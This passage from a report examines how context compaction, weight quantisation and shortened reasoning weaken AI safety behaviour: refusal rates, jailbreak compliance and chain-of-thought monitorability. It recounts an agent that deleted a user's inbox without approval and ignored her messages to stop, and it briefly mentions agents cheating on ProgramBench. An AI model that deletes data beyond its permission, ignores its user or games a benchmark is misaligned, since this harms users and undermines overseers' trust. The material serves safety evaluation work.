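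Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox and that she had to run to the computer to stop it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

The explanation rests on Yue's account alone. In a later post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had previously removed all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but that she might have missed one and had not yet worked that part out. The loss of the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages. But her account is plausible, because Salle and colleagues cite an experiment in which such constraints, like not deleting emails without confirmation, survived compaction only about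 17% of the time.

### Refusal in quantised models

Compaction mostly leaves intact the norms a model learned in training. Quantisation changes the weights, so it could damage those norms too.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised versions of six models with the originals. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters. The tests measured how often each version refused harmful requests and how closely its ordinary writing matched reference texts. In nine versions, the writing scores stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. The table shows some of these nine versions.

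| Model and format | Change in writing score, in points | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 4-bit GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, 4-bit GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Versions in GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers, did much better. At 4 bits or more, none changed the refusal rate by more than 2.73 points, according to an AI judge.

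The writing scores are weak evidence that the models' abilities were intact. Rounding is unlikely to have improved a Llama model's writing by 8.5 points, and similarity to a reference text is a poor measure of reasoning. The results do show that an operator who checks only text quality can miss a collapse in refusals.

Kadadekar also tested truthfulness and social bias, and found no consistent link between these and writing quality. As precision changed, the truthfulness and bias scores moved in the same direction as writing quality in some models and in the opposite direction in others. The truthfulness results are less certain than the bias results, because two AI judges agreed on 73.8% of the truthfulness labels, compared with 98.0% of the bias labels.

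### Why the audits disagree

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes, in both directions. With 4-bit weights, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 45.0% in BF16. The 4-bit model also refused harmless requests written like jailbreaks more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

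Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts when quantised from BF16 to 4 bits. But when its reply already began by complying with a harmful request, it went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% in BF16. By Kaya's own labels, made without knowing which version wrote each reply, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

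Quantising to 8 bits did not clearly change any model's rate of compliance, but it did change many individual replies. In the test with the forced opening, 8-bit weights switched the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. A quantised model's different answer to a single prompt is therefore not evidence of a safety problem.

Quantising Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ made it less safe in Kadadekar's tests but safer in Kaya's. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 20.9 percentage points in Kadadekar's tests, while its compliance rate for jailbreak prompts fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's. The two studies used different prompts and software, and Kaya's further experiments suggest why the software might matter.

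Kaya tested whether any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would have the same effect, by building versions of each model with

new weight = original weight + a × rounding error

The factor a multiplies the rounding error in each weight. If a weight of 0.37 rounds to 0.4, the error is 0.03. Ordinary quantisation corresponds to a = 1, which gives 0.4. Setting a = ½ gives 0.385, and a = −1 gives 0.34, an error of the same size in the opposite direction. In both models whose behaviour had changed, the change grew roughly in proportion to a and appeared to reverse at a = −1. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size, the average effect was close to zero.

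The effect therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between methods and can differ between programs that implement the same method. General ability was a poor predictor of the effect. With half the usual rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

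Quantising a model to a given bit width sometimes reduces safety behaviour more than general ability, but not always. At 8 bits, both usually stay close to the original. At 4 bits, some quantised models refuse far less while their writing looks as good as before, others barely change, and a few refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in earlier research. Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested a large model or one trained to write long chains of thought.

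### Whether the reasoning remains useful for monitoring

Researchers hope to catch misbehaviour by having people or a second model read the chain of thought. This works only if the reasoning shows what influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that most of the user's colleagues would choose option A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

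Quantisation seems to do modest damage to models' explanations of their answers. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the explanations were written as step-by-step reasoning. Quantisation reduced their faithfulness, meaning how well they reflect the real basis of the answer, by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%. The models were not trained for long reasoning, and the researchers did not measure how much misbehaviour a monitor would catch.

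Lotfi and colleagues found that coarse rounding made some reasoning models reach the right answer and then fail to commit to it. A monitor could therefore have more text to read and less reason to expect the final answer to follow from that text.

For shorter reasoning, the results conflict. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason more briefly. They measured faithfulness by having other models predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without access to its chain of thought:

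gain = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Training for brevity lowered the gain in 11 of 15 settings. One version of Olmo3-7B wrote about 70% less, and its gain fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But a version of Qwen3-8B wrote 65% less, and its gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

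Most of the loss came from less consistent answers rather than missing information. On a diabetes prediction task, for example, the original Olmo model based its answers almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning reflected this. After training, its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. By contrast, the trained models still mentioned misleading hints about as often as the originals did, except after very heavy shortening.

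*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a less reassuring pattern in Qwen3-4B. Across eight methods for making the model reason more briefly or at greater length, those that produced shorter output also tended to make it mention hints less often (correlation 0.63). If each method counts as one data point, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the training experiments.

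None of these experiments cut off a chain of thought partway through. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that would suit such a test. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the final answer. A token limit would leave the text legible but lower its coverage if the model had not yet written a step needed for the answer. Researchers could score the reasoning on the same problems at several token limits and numerical precisions to see how far coverage falls.

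Losing the reasoning text altogether would probably harm monitoring much more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor reading only the final answer misses 55.4% of cases in which the reasoning acknowledges a misleading hint's influence. Outside monitors of some services are already close to this position. For example, OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

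### How much reliability says about safety

A safety test covers only the configuration the evaluators used. If they test a BF16 model with all its rules in context, and an operator then runs a 4-bit copy that compacts its history, the result may no longer apply. Evaluators don't need to test every configuration, which could be impractical when four precisions, three context settings and four levels of reasoning already make 48 combinations. They can concentrate on changes that have had large effects, such as 4-bit weights and compaction, and spend less time on 8-bit rounding.

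Errors also matter more when an agent acts on them. An agent can delete a file before anyone sees the mistake, whereas a person can check an answer before using it. Feedback such as failed tests gives agents some protection, and an operator can require approval for irreversible steps. In Yue's account, however, the agent lost the instruction to get approval. Such a requirement is safer in the software that executes the actions, where summarising the context cannot remove it.

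The loss of rules in particular is a reason to test safety separately from ability, because benchmark scores can hold steady while rules disappear. This may be an ordinary engineering fault with an easy remedy, which is a good reason to use the remedy, but operators still need to test that it works in their own system.

A model that works perfectly can still pursue a harmful aim or help a user pursue one, and greater reliability would make it more effective at either. The agents that cheated on ProgramBench had the rules in their context when they started. Good results under rounding, faults and compaction are therefore not evidence that a model has good aims. Failures under these conditions are still a safety concern, because refusals and rules protect people only if they keep working in ordinary use.

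Hardware faults probably cause far fewer mistakes than models make anyway. ByteDance's records suggest that defective chips might produce about 27,000 of every 100 million answers, whereas a model that is wrong 1% of the time gets a million of them wrong. This argument does not apply to quantisation, which affects every request, or to compaction, which can happen many times in one task. A low rate of accidental faults also does not rule out harm from deliberate attacks. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that induced faults can weaken safeguards, and Chen reports that manipulated summaries can do the same.

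Lost ability can also make a model less dangerous. A rough measure of the risk of misuse is

risk = P(the model complies) × P(its answer is good enough to cause harm)

Suppose that coarse rounding raises compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 20%, but lowers the chance that a compliant answer is usable from 50% to 20%. The chance that a harmful request gets a usable answer then falls from 5% to 4%. Kadadekar's results suggest that compliance can rise steeply while the writing stays fluent, so the risk could grow instead. But the largest increases were in models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters, which probably could not give much dangerous help at any precision. Such models could still cause accidents, such as deleting an inbox, which takes very little ability.

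### What a safety test would need to state

Operators can tell whether a test applies to their own system only if the evaluators state how they ran the model. The experiments suggest which of these details matter most.

| Setting | Details to state | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Bits per weight, quantisation method and software | Versions with the same number of bits can differ in how often they refuse |
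| Context | Compaction threshold, length of summaries and the model that writes them | Short summaries and some summarisers lose more rules |
| Rules | Whether they are in the system message or the conversation | In Chen's tests, compaction affected only rules outside the system message |
| Reasoning | Token budget and level of reasoning | Shorter reasoning can be a poorer guide to a model's answers |

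Salle and colleagues give most of these details for their experiments, including the exact model names, context windows, levels of reasoning and compaction thresholds. Their list of models omits numerical precision. They used the models through the companies' own interfaces, which do not normally show it, so only the companies could supply it.

*Beyond Training* describes an Anthropic feature that lets the model decide how much to reason about each request, so stating the setting used in a test does not always determine how the model will behave. A test at one setting then covers a range of reasoning lengths, and unusual requests in real use may lead to lengths outside that range. Evaluators could address this by reporting how many reasoning tokens the model used, a number that OpenAI's interface provides even though it hides the reasoning text.
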